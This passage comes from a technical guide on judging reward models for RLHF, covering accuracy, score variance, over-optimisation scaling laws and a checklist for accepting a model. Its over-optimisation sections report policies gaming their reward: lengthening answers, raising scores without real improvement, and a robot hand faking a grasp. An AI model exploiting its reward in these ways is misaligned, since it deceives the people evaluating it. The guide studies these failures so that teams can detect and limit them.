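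Accuracy predicted policy quality moderately well. The rank correlation between them (1 means the same order) was 0.75 when the reward model was used to pick the best of N responses, and 0.61 when it was used to train the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality. Calibration error barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is expected for best-of-N, because rescaling all the scores can change the calibration error but not which response scores highest.

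How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended on the test comparisons. Accuracy was less predictive when the comparisons used prompts unlike those used to test the policy, especially for PPO. For PPO, the most informative comparisons were between good and middling responses, probably because training soon moves the policy beyond the poor ones. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, but for PPO the advantage mostly vanished when the number of paid comparisons stayed the same. Using the policy's own responses didn't consistently help either, which seems to conflict with the results of Razin and colleagues. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues' reward models varied only in how noisy their labels were, not in where their training responses came from.

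Malik and colleagues found a similar contrast between using reward models to choose among responses and using them to train a policy. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with results from choosing the best of 16 responses. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Among those that suited the policy, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

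Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, while these reward models had started from Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1. Even that difference in starting model lowered the results substantially. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to use a good reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

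For generative reward models, it helps to check the written reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) tested several models that chose the right response in 73% to 76% of HelpSteer3 comparisons. Their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained with them. A measure that combined accuracy with the soundness of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95.

### When accurate scores are too close together

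Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs differences between them. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable weight. If the policy writes response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, training without a penalty changes that weight in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar{r}\bigr)$$

where $r(y)$ is the response's score and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every change is tiny.

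Suppose a policy nearly always writes either a clear explanation or a muddled one, and almost never writes an insult. A reward model scores the three responses 0.51, 0.50 and −1. The order is correct, but training on these scores pushes the policy only weakly toward the clear explanation. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve this if the team first puts every reward model on a common scale, because most of the range is taken up by the gap between the explanations and the insult, which the policy almost never writes.

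Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward model's scores for the policy's own responses have low variance, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound on that time tenfold.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models they compared kept the true order exactly, but its scores were closer together than the true ones.

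| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. One of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the prompts. But with longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

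After one pass, the variance of the scores correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but this came from only six reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and the policy's scores rose without its responses getting better. Accuracy and variance therefore both matter, and both depend on the policy. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one policy wasn't always the best for another.

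A team can measure the spread of the reward model's scores without any labels by generating, say, ten responses to each training prompt and scoring them. If, for most prompts, the model gives almost the same score to responses that people can easily tell apart, it needs more comparisons between responses like these.

### Over-optimisation

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Picking the highest-scoring responses selects for both. Wen and colleagues assume in one calculation that true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, a reward model that orders 75% of random pairs correctly has errors as large as the real differences, so only half of any score advantage is real. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is real.

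In that simple case, the policy still improves, but by less than its scores do. The policy gets worse if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length: if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy can then keep lengthening its answers long after this stops helping. The labels don't correct the error because annotators never saw answers that long.

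To measure the effect cheaply, Gao and colleagues had a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked the larger one's score, which they called the gold score. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

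$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, while the smaller reward model's own score keeps rising. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, and by $d = 4$ the gain is down to 0.8. The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so this peak comes at about the best of 1,400 responses.

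Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but four times as much data helped a lot. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and correcting for length didn't eliminate it. NVIDIA also found it in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained policies with reward models of different sizes. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length stayed much more stable and the results were better.

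Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given amount of data can take a policy. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Letting the policy move further stops paying once $K$ is larger than about $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by only about 2.3.

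Tests of the theory used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. Each additional comparison therefore helps less than the one before. But the larger datasets also covered more prompts, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. The experiments used best-of-N and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without human labels or an actual training run.

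### Catching it and limiting it

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is that the reward model's score keeps rising while people stop preferring the new responses. To check for this, a team can save copies of the policy during training and have annotators compare each copy's responses with the previous copy's. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a clear decline. Between these checks, the team can watch for sudden changes in length, formatting, repetition or flattery, and score samples with a second reward model not used in training.

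Fresh labels attack the cause, because they cover the responses where the errors now are. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If a team divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the same values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before and $d = 5$, four rounds raise the gain from 3.4 to 4.8. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances can be added across rounds. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

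A cheaper option is to limit how far the policy moves, either by stopping training early or by using the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at the same distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The right limit differs between reward models, so it is better to find it with human checks than to copy one from another project.

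Combining several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models give one response scores of 4, 4 and −1, and another response scores of 2, 2 and 2. The first has the higher average, but the second ranks higher if each response is judged by its lowest score. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, get a similarly cautious score from a single model by drawing many possible scores for each response and using a low estimate. Neither method removes an error that all the scores share. If the annotators favoured long answers, every model trained on their labels will score long answers higher. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that combining reward models reduces exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it.

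Human checks can fail in the same way as the labels. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The reward model may have predicted the human labels perfectly. Catching such a fault takes a better view of the result, such as one from a second camera, or, for text, an annotator with the time and tools to check the facts.

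### Accepting or rejecting a reward model

1. **Test accuracy on the current policy's responses, with several votes per comparison.** Reject the model if it often contradicts near-unanimous votes or barely beats a rule such as "choose the longer one". Don't reject it for missing 100%, or for errors on evenly split comparisons.
2. **Look at each important kind of request separately.** A good average doesn't make up for failure on medical questions if the product will answer them.
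3. **Check calibration.** If the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, rescale the scores. Reject the model only if the errors differ between kinds of request and the team needs the probabilities.
4. **Run the benchmarks closest to the intended use.** Investigate low scores, but don't choose between good models by their rank.
5. **Measure the spread of scores among the policy's own responses.** If clearly different responses get almost the same score, collect more comparisons of them before training.
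6. **Try best-of-N before reinforcement learning.** Have people compare the highest-scoring of 4, 16 and 64 responses with a random one from the same policy. Reject the model if they don't prefer its choices, or if they like them less as N grows.
7. **Do a short training run and have people compare the saved copies.** Accept the model only up to the point where their preference stops growing.
8. **Repeat the tests when the policy changes.** A reward model that passed with last month's policy may fail on the responses of this month's.
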